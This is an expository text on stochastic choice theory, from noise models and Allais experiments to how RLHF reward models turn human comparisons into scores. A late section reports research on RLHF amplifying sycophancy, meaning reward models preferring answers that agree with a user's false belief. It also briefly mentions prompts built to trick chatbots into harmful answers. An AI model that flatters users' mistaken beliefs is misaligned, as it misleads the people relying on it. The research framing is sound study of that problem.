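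Tversky's *elimination by aspects* is also a moderate utility model, and it has a simple psychological interpretation. Each option is a collection of desirable features with different weights. A person choosing between two options ignores the features they share, picks one of the remaining features at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and takes the option that has it. If x has all of y's features and at least one more, the person always chooses x. Similar options share most of their features, so d is small and even a slight advantage can be decisive.

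Moderate utility fits the results for the Caltech gambles and the rectangles, but not for Mellers's gambles. There it predicts that people will choose A over C at least 59% of the time, and they did so 51% of the time. If the shortfall isn't due to chance or to combining people with different tastes, similarity must affect more than the noise. Mellers and Biagini thought it did, and suggested that similar probabilities made people give more weight to the prizes.

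### When more risk aversion produces riskier choices

Using a noise model to measure risk aversion raises another problem. A more risk-averse person should choose the riskier gamble less often, but Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that adding equal noise to expected utility can make the model predict that they choose it more often.

In their example, a person chooses between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The utility of m dollars is m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), or the logarithm of m when ω is 1. A higher ω means more risk aversion, and an expected-utility maximiser without noise takes the gamble only if ω is below about 0.19. With logistic noise of a fixed size, the formula gives the following probabilities.

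| Risk aversion ω | Sure sum the gamble is worth | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% |
| 0.32 | $3.89 | 33% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% |
| 3 | $1.05 | 39% |

Once risk aversion passes about 0.75, a more risk-averse person takes the gamble *more* often. Someone who thinks the gamble is worth $1.11 chooses it over $5 as often as someone who thinks it is worth $3.89, so a researcher who sees it chosen 33% of the time can't tell which of them made the choices.

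The cause is the scale of the utility function. As ω rises above 0.75, this formula brings the relevant utilities closer together, and the gap between the two expected utilities shrinks towards zero. The noise stays the same size, so the choice approaches a coin toss. The scale is arbitrary in expected utility theory, but once a researcher adds noise of a fixed size, it determines how often people in the model make mistakes.

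Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the problem arises for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier than the other, with either of the two most common families of utility function and any independent, identically distributed noise. The problem also affects estimates from real choices. In a sample of 253 people, the usual model gave an average risk aversion of 0.66, while a model without the problem gave 0.75. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

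Wilcox's *contextual utility* fixes the scale separately for each pair. It divides the gap in expected utility by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst outcomes in that pair:

P(x,y) = F(λ[U(x) − U(y)] / [u(best) − u(worst)]),

where λ is the person's precision. In the example, the rescaled gap between the gamble and the sure $5 goes from −0.03 at a risk aversion of 0.32 to −0.71 at 2, so the more risk-averse person now takes the gamble less often. But the repair does not work in general for gambles with more than three possible outcomes. It also leaves the problem of dominated options. A 49% chance of $20 falls short of a 50% chance of $20 by only 0.01 on this scale, so contextual utility still predicts something close to a coin toss unless λ is very large.

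Loomes and Sugden proposed a *random preference* model in 1995. The person draws a utility function for each choice, as in the random expected utility model, and then makes no errors. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend a version in which only ω varies. In their example, the person takes the gamble when ω is below 0.19 on that occasion, so the chance of taking it always falls as the person's typical risk aversion rises.

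Random preferences also explain why people rarely choose a dominated gamble, because every utility function that increases with money ranks the plainly better gamble higher. They explain why some comparisons are harder than others, too. Nearly every draw ranks two similar gambles in the same order, while the order of a safe and a risky gamble depends on the draw. But the model rules out choosing dominated gambles entirely, and the Caltech students chose them 4% to 5% of the time. Changing tastes for risk also can't explain why people misjudge the areas of rectangles. The model therefore needs at least some ordinary error as well.

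Not everyone agrees that this result is a reason to abandon equal noise. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept much of the criticism but argue that it sometimes demands too much, because when both options are risky, it is less obvious that a more risk-averse person must choose the safer one more often. They also show that some existing models meet a weaker requirement, including one that adds noise to the sure sum a gamble is worth instead of to its expected utility. In the example, the gamble is worth $1.11 less than $5 to the first person and $3.89 less to the second, so with equal noise in dollars, the second, more risk-averse person would choose the $5 more often, as expected.

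### Noise in the perception of numbers

All these models start from a formula for the noise, but another approach starts from how people perceive quantities. It predicts that noise will bias choices as well as make them vary.

Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed a model of this kind in 2021. A person who sees a sum of money forms a noisy impression of its logarithm, so errors are proportional to the sum. An unusually large impression is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, so it makes sense to adjust it towards the sums one usually meets. The weight on the impression is

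β = σ² / (σ² + ν²),

where σ² is the variance of the logarithms of the sums the person expects and ν² is the variance of the noise. More noise means a lower β and a larger adjustment.

Suppose this person cares only about the average payoff. They choose between C dollars for sure and X dollars with probability p. Because the adjustment compresses the ratio of X to C, they choose each option half the time when

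X/C = (1/p)^(1/β).

With perfect perception, β is 1, and a 50% chance of $20 is as good as a certain $10. If β is 0.8, the prize has to be about $23.80 for the gamble to be as good as the $10. The person looks risk-averse only because they see large sums as smaller than they are.

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) measured a related kind of imprecision by asking people how sure they were that their own valuations were right. When probabilities changed, people who were less sure changed their valuations less. Prospect theory describes such weak responses with a curved weighting function, but they could also come from people falling back on a middling answer when they are unsure.

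*Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons* (Mezzadri and Woodford, 2026) reports an experiment in which preferences played no part. In it, 112 people saw two sequences of seven numbers, one pair at a time, and were paid for identifying the sequence with the larger average. The same sequences appeared with different pairings. In a shorter example, 20, 50 and 80 can be paired with 23, 53 and 83, so that the second number is always 3 larger. Shifting the second sequence to 53, 83 and 23 changes the differences to 33, 33 and −57, but their total is still 9.

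People were more accurate when the paired numbers were close together. If they had valued each sequence separately and then compared the results, the pairing could not have mattered, however noisy their valuations were. Mezzadri and Woodford compared two explanations. People might distort large differences before adding them up, which would bias the total, or large differences might add more noise. The relative importance of the two varied between people, and a model that included both predicted the answers best. Adding up numbers shown for about half a second is not much like choosing a job, but the result shows that noise can depend on the pair even when people don't have to weigh one attribute against another.

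### Separating utility from noise

Because there are so many noise models, the same choices can support quite different conclusions about utility. In the following example, two people follow the moderate utility model with a normal curve and choose identically.

| Pair | Chance of choosing the first option | First person: gap in utility ÷ noise | Second person: gap in utility ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
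| x and y | 76% | 7 ÷ 10 | 7 ÷ 10 |
| y and z | 76% | 7 ÷ 10 | 14 ÷ 20 |
| x and z | 92% | 14 ÷ 10 | 21 ÷ 15 |

For the first person, y is exactly halfway between x and z. For the second, y is twice as far from z as from x, but y and z are harder to compare. We couldn't tell the two people apart from their choices among these three options, however many we observed. He and Natenzon note that binary choices among a finite set of options generally do not determine u, d and F uniquely. Researchers have to add assumptions, such as a formula for d based on the options' attributes, and their estimates of utility depend on those assumptions.

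The kind of noise affects how much people lose by their mistakes. Under equal noise, people make frequent mistakes only when the options are worth nearly the same, so they lose little by each one. If a comparison is hard, a person may often choose a much worse option. And if people's answers differ only because their tastes do, as they may in the snack data, they aren't making mistakes.

Within moderate utility, choice frequencies reveal the order of the options, because someone chooses x over y more than half the time exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y), whatever F and d are. But if noise can bias choices, even the order is uncertain. In the model of Khaw, Li and Woodford, the person with a β of 0.8 usually takes $10 over a 50% chance of $22, although they want the higher average payoff, which the gamble offers. Someone who perceives both sums perfectly, but whose utility for m dollars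 is m^0.8, is indifferent at the same points. If noise of a suitable size affects the logarithm of this second person's expected utility, both people will choose the gamble with the same probability for every X, C and p.

An experimenter could still tell the two people apart by making the sums harder to perceive, for example by showing them more briefly. Both people would become less consistent. The one who misperceives large sums would also rely more on the sums they usually encounter, and so would appear more risk-averse, while the other's points of indifference would not change.

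## Do people stand by their violations when shown them?

Two people may make the same choices, such as taking a sure $10, one only because they misperceive a larger prize and the other because they value certainty. The first would presumably like to be corrected, but the second would not. Researchers can try to tell them apart by showing people their violations of expected utility and asking whether they stand by them. If people retract the violations, expected utility may describe what they want even though it doesn't describe what they do. If they defend them, a researcher who fits an expected-utility function to their choices overrides their preferences.

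At the 1952 conference in Paris, Allais gave Savage a version of his two choices, and Savage's answers violated his own theory. They broke its *sure-thing principle*, which in Allais's problem amounts to the independence axiom. After thinking it over, Savage changed his answers to fit the theory, and he wrote in 1954 that he had corrected an error.

### Arguments for and against the principle

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem and then showed each of them an argument against their choices. People who had violated the axiom read Savage's argument that the part two options share gives no reason to choose one over the other. People who had followed it read Allais's argument that it makes sense to give up a chance at a larger prize when you can be certain of winning, but to go for the larger prize when you will probably win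 nothing either way. When everyone chose again, violations were still the most common pattern. But the choices were hypothetical, and 29 people are too few for much statistical analysis.

Experimenters at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real money.

| First pair of choices | Argument they read | Then followed the principle | Then violated it |
|---|---|---|---|
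| Followed the principle (87 people) | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| Violated the principle (60 people) | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

The overall rate of violations was about 41% both before and after people saw the arguments, but the arguments changed which violations they made. At first, about as many people made Allais's pair of choices as made the reverse pair. Afterwards, 50 made Allais's pair and only 11 made the reverse pair, for which nobody seems to have an argument. Of those who had started with Allais's pair, 16 switched to following the principle and 17 kept their choices.

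Some of this switching would have happened without any argument. In Spicer and colleagues' second experiment, people changed 24% of their answers when they met the same question again. At that rate, 36% of people (2 × 0.24 × 0.76) would change exactly one of two answers, which always turns a violation into compliance or compliance into a violation. In Osnabrück, 53% of violators switched to compliance and 38% of compliers switched to violation. Savage's argument may therefore have persuaded some violators, but probably far fewer than 53% of them. Allais's argument had a clearer effect on the direction of the switches. Switching without an argument should have produced both kinds of violation about equally often, but 31 of the 33 new violators made Allais's pair of choices. The Osnabrück experiment had no group that chose again without reading anything, which would have allowed a better comparison.

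### Endorsing the principle in advance

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more support for the axiom in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They asked participants which general rules they would like their choices to obey, with a financial incentive to answer sincerely. The participants then chose between gambles. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule they had selected, the researchers showed them the conflict and let them change the choices, give up the rule or leave both as they were.

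Most participants (83%) selected the sure-thing principle, but 75% of them then violated it, so about 62% of all participants endorsed the principle and broke it. When these violators saw the conflict, 34% changed their choices to follow the principle, 16% gave up the principle, and the other 50% left the contradiction unresolved.

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are mainly errors. Among people who resolved the conflict between the rule and their choices, about two thirds treated the choices as the error. But the largest group left the conflict unresolved, and these people are hard to classify. They may have cared about both the rule and their choices, found the conflict too small to bother with, or not understood it.

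The two experiments also asked for different judgments. It is easy to agree with the sure-thing principle when it is stated as a general rule, without what you might lose by following it. The Osnabrück participants considered it alongside the actual prizes, which make Allais's reason for breaking it easier to see. People may sincerely accept a principle in general and reject one of its consequences, and neither response is obviously the better guide to what they want.

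### What a revision shows

People might also revise their choices to please the experimenter. An argument in the instructions carries some authority, even though the Osnabrück participants read that they did not have to follow it. Obedience alone does not explain the results well, because people were significantly more likely to adopt the pattern Savage's argument recommended than the one Allais's did. In a related experiment, people who saw both arguments switched about as often as those who saw only the opposing one. The first result does not rule out some obedience, though, because people could have felt equal pressure from both arguments and found one more convincing.

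Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants a contradiction between their own answers, which puts less pressure on them to agree with an expert but more pressure to look consistent. Wanting to look consistent would not by itself favour keeping the axiom, since giving it up also removes the contradiction. But some people may find it less embarrassing to admit a mistake in choosing between gambles than to abandon an axiom they have just endorsed. The experiment also offered control rules with no normative appeal, and participants selected these significantly less often, so they were not just approving every rule they saw.

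Refusing to revise is equally ambiguous. The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed testing whether a choice is rational by confronting people with it and seeing whether they regret it. By this test, someone who sticks with Allais's choices because they did not understand the explanation still counts as rational. That may be a reasonable use of "rational", but such a person has not considered the axiom and rejected it.

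If revision removes mistakes, it should usually make choices more consistent. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, tested this with a task in which people divided hypothetical money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates. Choices in this task are inconsistent if, for example, someone picks one division when they could have had another for less, and elsewhere does the opposite. The consistency scores measure how nearly a person's choices fit *any* utility function, a weaker requirement than expected utility. When 97 people could revise some of their choices, their average consistency fell slightly. Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman had earlier found that revision increased consistency, and Nitsch and colleagues accept that the result may depend on how the task looks on the screen.

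The scores are also a poor way to tell consistent people from inconsistent ones. Nitsch and colleagues measured their reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. By the usual standards, a reliability below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. Reliability was 0.51 for one common score and 0.53 for another when the same people returned after five months, and between 0.07 and 0.41 across three displays of the same task. This seems to be mainly because most people were quite consistent, so they differed little from one another. The group's average score predicted a person's next score about twice as well as that person's own previous score did.

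### Mistakes about sums with no risk

A researcher can also look for mistakes without asking anyone to reconsider. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea removed the risk from lotteries to see whether the usual violations would disappear. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In one lottery, 90 boxes contained $25 and ten were empty, and the participant received the contents of one box picked at random. In its "mirror," the boxes were the same, but the participant received their total value divided by 100, a certain $22.50. Taste for risk cannot affect the value of a mirror, so anyone who values this one at more or less than $22.50 is making a mistake.

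In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. With lotteries, they showed the fourfold pattern that prospect theory predicts, overvaluing small chances of a gain and undervaluing large ones, with the reverse for losses. With mirrors, this pattern was about 97% as strong, and loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, was about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly with lotteries also tended to do so with mirrors (a correlation of 0.62), and only 14% showed them with lotteries alone.

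Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value, and that we can learn little from it about people's taste for risk. If so, anyone who interprets a probability-weighting function fitted to choices as a preference is treating people's mistakes as part of what they want. That would support expected utility as an account of what people want, but it would also make their ordinary choices less reliable evidence of what they want.

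*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) argues that the participants were confused. Three quarters of them made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions, and these people's valuations were very noisy. They chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies. The remaining quarter mostly valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

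In a revised version of the comment, the critics add that noise alone can create the fourfold pattern. If someone names sums between $0 and $25 at random, the sums will average $12.50, which is far too high for a 10% chance of $25 and far too low for a 90% chance. If the same people answer carelessly in both tasks, noise will also produce a correlation between their valuations of lotteries and mirrors. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility of Preference Elicitation Mechanisms*, another comment on the experiment, reports that 55% of people put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on ten, which is direct evidence of careless answers.

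In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that his critics reached their result by using medians. Among people who made no mistakes on the questions, the median error with mirrors was at or near zero, but the average still differed from zero in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of the errors ran in that direction, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors remained similarly strong. He had also designed the questions to teach the rules, and people made fewer mistakes as they went along. He says he never claimed that lotteries and mirrors were identical, and that his argument rests on the correlation.

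The reply shows that people who answered every question correctly still made some mistakes, but the direction of those mistakes does not reveal their cause. If random slips were spread evenly between $0 and $25, 90% of them would fall below $22.50. For the lotteries with a 25% or 75% chance of winning, 75% of slips would run in prospect theory's direction, so carelessness would produce an imbalance of about three to one. But carelessness doesn't show that people's lottery valuations reflect their tastes, because someone who is careless with mirrors is probably careless with lotteries too.

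### Three ways to look for mistakes

*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to identify choices that a better-informed or more careful person with the same aims would change: checking whether people understood the options, asking how confident they are, and testing whether the same pattern occurs without risk, as Oprea did.

In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30, or between the same options with both probabilities divided by five. The common ratio effect in the table is how much more often, in percentage points, people chose the safer option in the first kind of choice than in the second.

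| Method | Common ratio effect | What an analyst would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Check understanding | 15 points with correct answers, 8 with errors | The effect is not a mistake |
| Ask for confidence out of 100 | 19 points at 50 or above, −15 below 50 | The *absence* of the effect is a mistake |
| Remove the risk | 17 points with risk, 14 without | The effect is a mistake |

The methods' results differed in the same way for people's reluctance to take small risks. An analyst who dropped low-confidence choices would conclude that people dislike risk more than they appear to in the full data, while one who relied on the comparison with riskless choices might conclude that they don't dislike it at all.

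Bernheim and colleagues found problems with all three methods. The comprehension check missed about a quarter of the plain mistakes people made in riskless choices. To see what low confidence meant, the researchers asked another 600 people to explain it. For risky choices, the most common explanation was that the chosen option might turn out badly, which got the top rating in half of the cases. A reason that implied people might have chosen wrongly, such as not understanding the options, got a top rating in only 22% of cases. Someone can be sure that a gamble is right for them and still report low confidence because they may lose.

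As Oprea's critics suspected, confusion affected the comparison with riskless choices. In 12% of riskless tasks, people described at least one option as if it were risky. The apparent common ratio effect was 23 points in those tasks but only 4 in the other riskless tasks.

Bernheim and colleagues ran a further experiment with 1,200 people, using Oprea's display of the options and a similar comprehension quiz. The following figures come from the first set of questions each person answered.

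| | Chose the sure sum over a gamble | Chose "safe" when there was no risk | Common ratio effect with risk | Same effect without risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes on the quiz | 81% | 49% | 16 points | 0 points |
| At least one mistake | 75% | 58% | 10 points | 4 points |

Without risk, the "safe" option was the better one half the time, so the correct figure in the third column is 50%. The people who understood the tasks best matched that figure almost exactly, but they were more cautious with real gambles than the others. This is hard to explain if caution is a mistake caused by inattention. In the main experiment, errors on practice questions also predicted later misunderstandings, even though people had been corrected. This undermines Oprea's view that such questions remove the confusion.

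These results favour Oprea's critics, but they do not fully settle the dispute. Bernheim and colleagues studied choices and the common ratio effect, whereas Oprea's main results concern valuations, the fourfold pattern and loss aversion. Even with an on-screen reminder that there was no risk, people still picked the smaller of two certain payments 27% of the time. Complicated descriptions do cause mistakes, though not always the ones prospect theory would predict.

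People who understand the questions can show a common ratio effect without rejecting independence. In the main experiment, people who filled in a table describing each option before choosing took the safer option 74% of the time in the first kind of choice and about 59% in the second. The safer option won a majority both times, so noise of a constant size could explain the drop, as it could in many earlier common-ratio experiments. Expected-utility maximisers who understood every question could therefore have shown the same effect, and they would have had no violation to retract.

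## What a reward model assumes when it turns human comparisons into a utility

Developers of language models routinely fit a numerical score to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to give answers with high scores. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, and the model that produces the scores is the *reward model*. To fit a reward model, developers must assume something about why people's choices vary, as experimenters must when they study choices between gambles.

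### From comparisons to scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the method to train simulated robots and programs that play video games. People watched pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each clip one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a choice for each clip and discarded the pairs that people could not compare. The data therefore did not record incomplete preferences, and the reward model still gave every clip a score.

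The reward model was a neural network that gave each moment of behaviour a reward, and a clip's score r was the sum of its rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model it used, the probability of choosing one clip over another depended only on the difference between their scores.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the network to minimise the sum, over all comparisons, of

−log P(chosen clip, rejected clip).

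This loss is 0.11 if the network gave the chosen clip a probability of 90% and 2.30 if the probability was 10%, so it is largest when the network is confident and wrong. Meanwhile, the robot or game-playing program learned to maximize the predicted reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

For language models, the two clips become two answers to a prompt, but the likelihood and the loss stay the same. As Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe the usual procedure, developers then adjust the language model to maximise

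expected reward − β × KL,

where KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they were before this stage, and β sets the penalty for moving. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the reward rewritten in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so it makes the same assumptions about people.

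### Inconsistency as error

Bradley–Terry reward models fully adopt the view that inconsistent choices are noise. They assume that every answer has a fixed score, that anyone who picks the lower-scoring answer has made an error, and that the error rate depends only on the gap between the scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe the model as the common way to allow for people being "noisy and/or inconsistent", though it allows only for inconsistency of this kind. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) models rewards more generally, as probability distributions, and recovers Bradley–Terry only under specific assumptions about those distributions.

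Christiano and colleagues found that they needed a further kind of error. In the Bradley–Terry model, mistakes disappear as the gap grows, but a tired or distracted person will sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. They therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the formula to

P(x,y) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + e^−[r(x) − r(y)]).

As with gambles, only the error rate shows how large the utility gap between two answers is. If people always preferred one answer to the other, the plain Bradley–Terry loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would fit best.

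The fitted gaps are misleading if some differences are easier to see than others. Suppose annotators reject an answer with a spelling mistake 95% of the time, but reject one with a subtle and dangerous factual error only 60% of the time, because many of them miss it. The fitted gaps are 2.94 and 0.41, so the reward model penalises the spelling mistake about seven times as heavily as the factual error, although every annotator who noticed both would probably consider the factual error worse.

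Comparisons also don't determine the level of the scores. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. A worked example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) recovers the reward differences within each of its two situations exactly, but gets the level wrong in both.

### Fitting a score to a cycle

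Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, like Jim's adviser with her three meeting places. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, every option wins half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are all equal and the reward model predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693 per comparison, while predicting the true percentages would give 0.637, the lowest average possible. A developer who looked only at the loss could easily mistake these people for nearly indifferent.

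Now suppose nobody compares A with C. The odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, so the model multiplies them to get 4 to 1 for A over C, or 80%. The true figure is 33%, but the model fits the collected data perfectly, so the error does not show up in the loss.

Adding a few of the missing comparisons barely improves the model's prediction. If people compare A with C one tenth as often as they compare the other pairs, the model still predicts that 74% will choose A over C. So for people with cyclic preferences, the fitted ranking depends on which pairs the developer collected. A language model can produce far more answers to a prompt than anyone could compare in pairs, so most of a reward model's predictions are about pairs that no one has compared.

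### A gamble that nobody was asked about

The second example has no cycle. Suppose that 90% of choices between A and B favour A, and 80% of choices between B and C favour B. The odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the fitted score gaps are ln 9 = 2.20 and ln 4 = 1.39. With C's score set to 0, B scores 1.39 and A scores 3.58.

A language model usually samples its answers from a distribution, so training it means choosing among gambles over answers. A gamble that gives A with probability q and C otherwise has an expected reward of 3.58q, which equals B's score of 1.39 when q is about 39%. Training by expected reward therefore treats getting B for certain as equal to a 39% chance of A and a 61% chance of C, though nobody was asked about a gamble.

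The figure also depends on what the developer assumes about errors.

| Assumption about errors | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C | Chance of A that makes the gamble as good as B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.20 | 1.39 | 39% |
| Thurstone's Case V | 1.81 | 1.19 | 40% |
| Bradley–Terry with 10% random answers | 2.83 | 1.61 | 36% |
| Bradley–Terry, with half as much noise between A and B | 1.10 | 1.39 | 56% |

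It matters a great deal here whether the noise is the same for every pair, and experiments with gambles suggest that it often isn't. The shape of the noise distribution makes little difference.

Maximising expected reward makes two assumptions that the comparisons cannot test, because annotators choose between definite answers and never between gambles. The first is that people's preferences among gambles over answers satisfy independence. The second is that the utilities revealed by choices among those gambles would match the scale fitted from annotators' error rates. Even a perfect expected-utility maximiser could violate the second. Suppose A is excellent medical advice, B is adequate and C is harmful, but annotators find it hard to tell B from C. On the fitted scores, a system that gives A half the time and C half the time scores higher (1.79 on average) than one that always gives B (1.39),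 although most patients would presumably prefer the system that always gives B.

A developer with millions of users has a fair argument for averaging *some* utility. Each user receives a single answer and never faces the gamble, so the probabilities become shares of people, and adding up how well each person fares is a reasonable way to compare systems. But this argument doesn't show that the developer should average a score derived from how often annotators disagree.

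### Pooling people who disagree

Reward models usually learn from many annotators. If the annotators have different rankings, the Bradley–Terry model treats their disagreement as error, even if none of them makes a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is answering or which instructions they followed.

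They proved that if every pair is equally common in the data, and the score for each option can take any value, the fitted scores rank the options by their average win rate against the others. Voting theorists call this average the *Borda count*. The rankings match because, at the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must follow the same order as the observed averages. In the cycle above, every option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so the averages are equal and the scores are too.

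Ranking options by average win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average utility if hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to every option's utility, as in Thurstone's Case V. When people want different things, the two orders can differ. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20% gain 20 units. The average gain is 3.2 units, but answers with the information win only 20% of comparisons against answers without it, so the reward model gives them a lower score.

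The fitted order can go against both the majority and average utility, as the following group shows.

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, and B beats C unanimously, so every majority preference matches the order of average utility. But B's average win rate is 70%, while A's is 60%. The fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, and the model predicts that 42% of people will choose A over B.

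A better way of fitting comparisons would not solve this in general. If the low-income students gained 2 units instead of 20, every user would give the same answers, but the information would now reduce average utility by 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the higher average utility. Separate comparisons also cannot show what kinds of annotator a group contains. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that identifying these kinds requires rankings of at least three answers.

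Whether developers should want average utility is debatable. A utility function's scale is arbitrary, so averaging across people requires some way to put their utilities on a common scale. Average utility also gives great weight to anyone with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be dangerous. A weakness of the Borda count is that it rewards lying. If the 60% in the table claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 40% and A would come first.

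Siththaranjan and colleagues also found the effects of hidden context in a real dataset, in which annotators picked the more helpful answer for half of the pairs and the less harmful answer for the other half. They tested reward models trained on this dataset on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Comparisons used | Scored the harmful answer higher | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary questions |
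|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The annotators in the two halves followed different instructions, so it was a mistake to treat their disagreement as noise around a single utility. The combined model's scores are a compromise between the two sets of judgments, and they rank the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the trick prompts.

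### When the model of the human is wrong

When each option's score can be set independently, the fit at least preserves unanimous preferences. If everyone has a consistent ranking and places one option above another, that option has a higher average win rate and so gets a higher score. But a real reward model has to calculate its scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this restriction can be enough to overturn a unanimous preference, and Rawat sets out their construction.

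In a numerical example, each answer has two features. Sixty per cent of people like both features equally, while the other 40% dislike the first and don't care about the second. Most of the answers differ a lot in the first feature, and the best-fitting weights are positive for the first feature and about zero for the second. If two answers are nearly identical, but one has 0.01 less of the first feature and 0.02 more of the second, both groups prefer that one. The 60% gain more than they lose, and the 40% get less of what they dislike. The reward model scores it lower. In Rawat's simulation, this error became more common as the number of comparisons grew, until it occurred every time. Large neural networks have far more than two weights, so the result shows that the error is possible but not how common it is.

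Errors that all run in the same direction become part of the utility, because the Bradley–Terry model has no term for bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies language models' tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Annotators may favour an agreeable answer because it seems supportive, or because they share the belief.

Shapira and colleagues measure the bias by converting the rate at which an agreeing answer beats a correcting one into log-odds, then averaging over all such pairs. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the gap between the two groups' mean scores. Otherwise, even the direction of the measured bias can be wrong. In their counterexample, answers *a* and *b* agree with the user, while *c* and *d* correct the user. The language model gives the four answers with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%,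 respectively.

| | Chosen over *c* | Chosen over *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* (agrees) | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| *b* (agrees) | 35.6% | 98.0% |

The average log-odds are 0.316 in favour of agreeing, because *b* beats *d* so heavily. Yet the fitted reward model scores the agreeing answers 0.066 lower on average, because the fit depends on win rates rather than log-odds, and the agreeing answers win only 48% of these comparisons when weighted by how often each occurs.

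The example needs very unusual preferences, though. People choose *b* over *d* 98% of the time, *d* over *c* 94% and *c* over *b* 64%, which is a strong cycle. These rates also break the triangle inequality by a wide margin (0.98 + 0.94 − 0.36 is 1.57), so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce them. Shapira and colleagues also prove that the direction is safe when the model's predictions are close enough to the true rates, but the predictions must be very close. For a bias of 0.316, with all true and predicted rates between 10% and 90%, they must be off by less than 2.8 percentage points on average.

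The more practical worry is the ordinary case, in which a biased comparison produces a biased reward. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts that included a user's mistaken belief. On about 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than answers that corrected the mistake. They used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answers, so differences in style could explain part of the gap.

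### Training based on prospect theory

If people don't maximise expected utility, developers could build a better theory of choice into training. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried this with *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO), which uses single answers that people have labelled desirable or undesirable instead of comparisons.

KTO measures an answer's reward by how much more likely the language model has become to give it since training began, on a logarithmic scale. It compares this reward with a reference point, the average reward over the answers the model now gives. A desirable answer gains value as its reward rises relative to the reference point, and an undesirable answer gains value as its reward falls. The value levels off in both directions, as in prospect theory, but KTO uses a logistic curve because Tversky and Kahneman's power function made the optimisation unstable. KTO also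 replaces prospect theory's single number for loss aversion with separate weights for desirable and undesirable answers, so it treats losses as worse than gains only if a developer sets the weights that way.

Ethayarajh and colleagues left probability weighting out of KTO, arguing that people never see the full distribution of a language model's answers. That is reasonable for a user who reads one answer. But prospect theory uses probability weighting to explain Allais's choices and the common ratio effect. KTO uses the theory's reference point and curved value function, which someone who obeys independence could also have, and omits the part that conflicts with independence.

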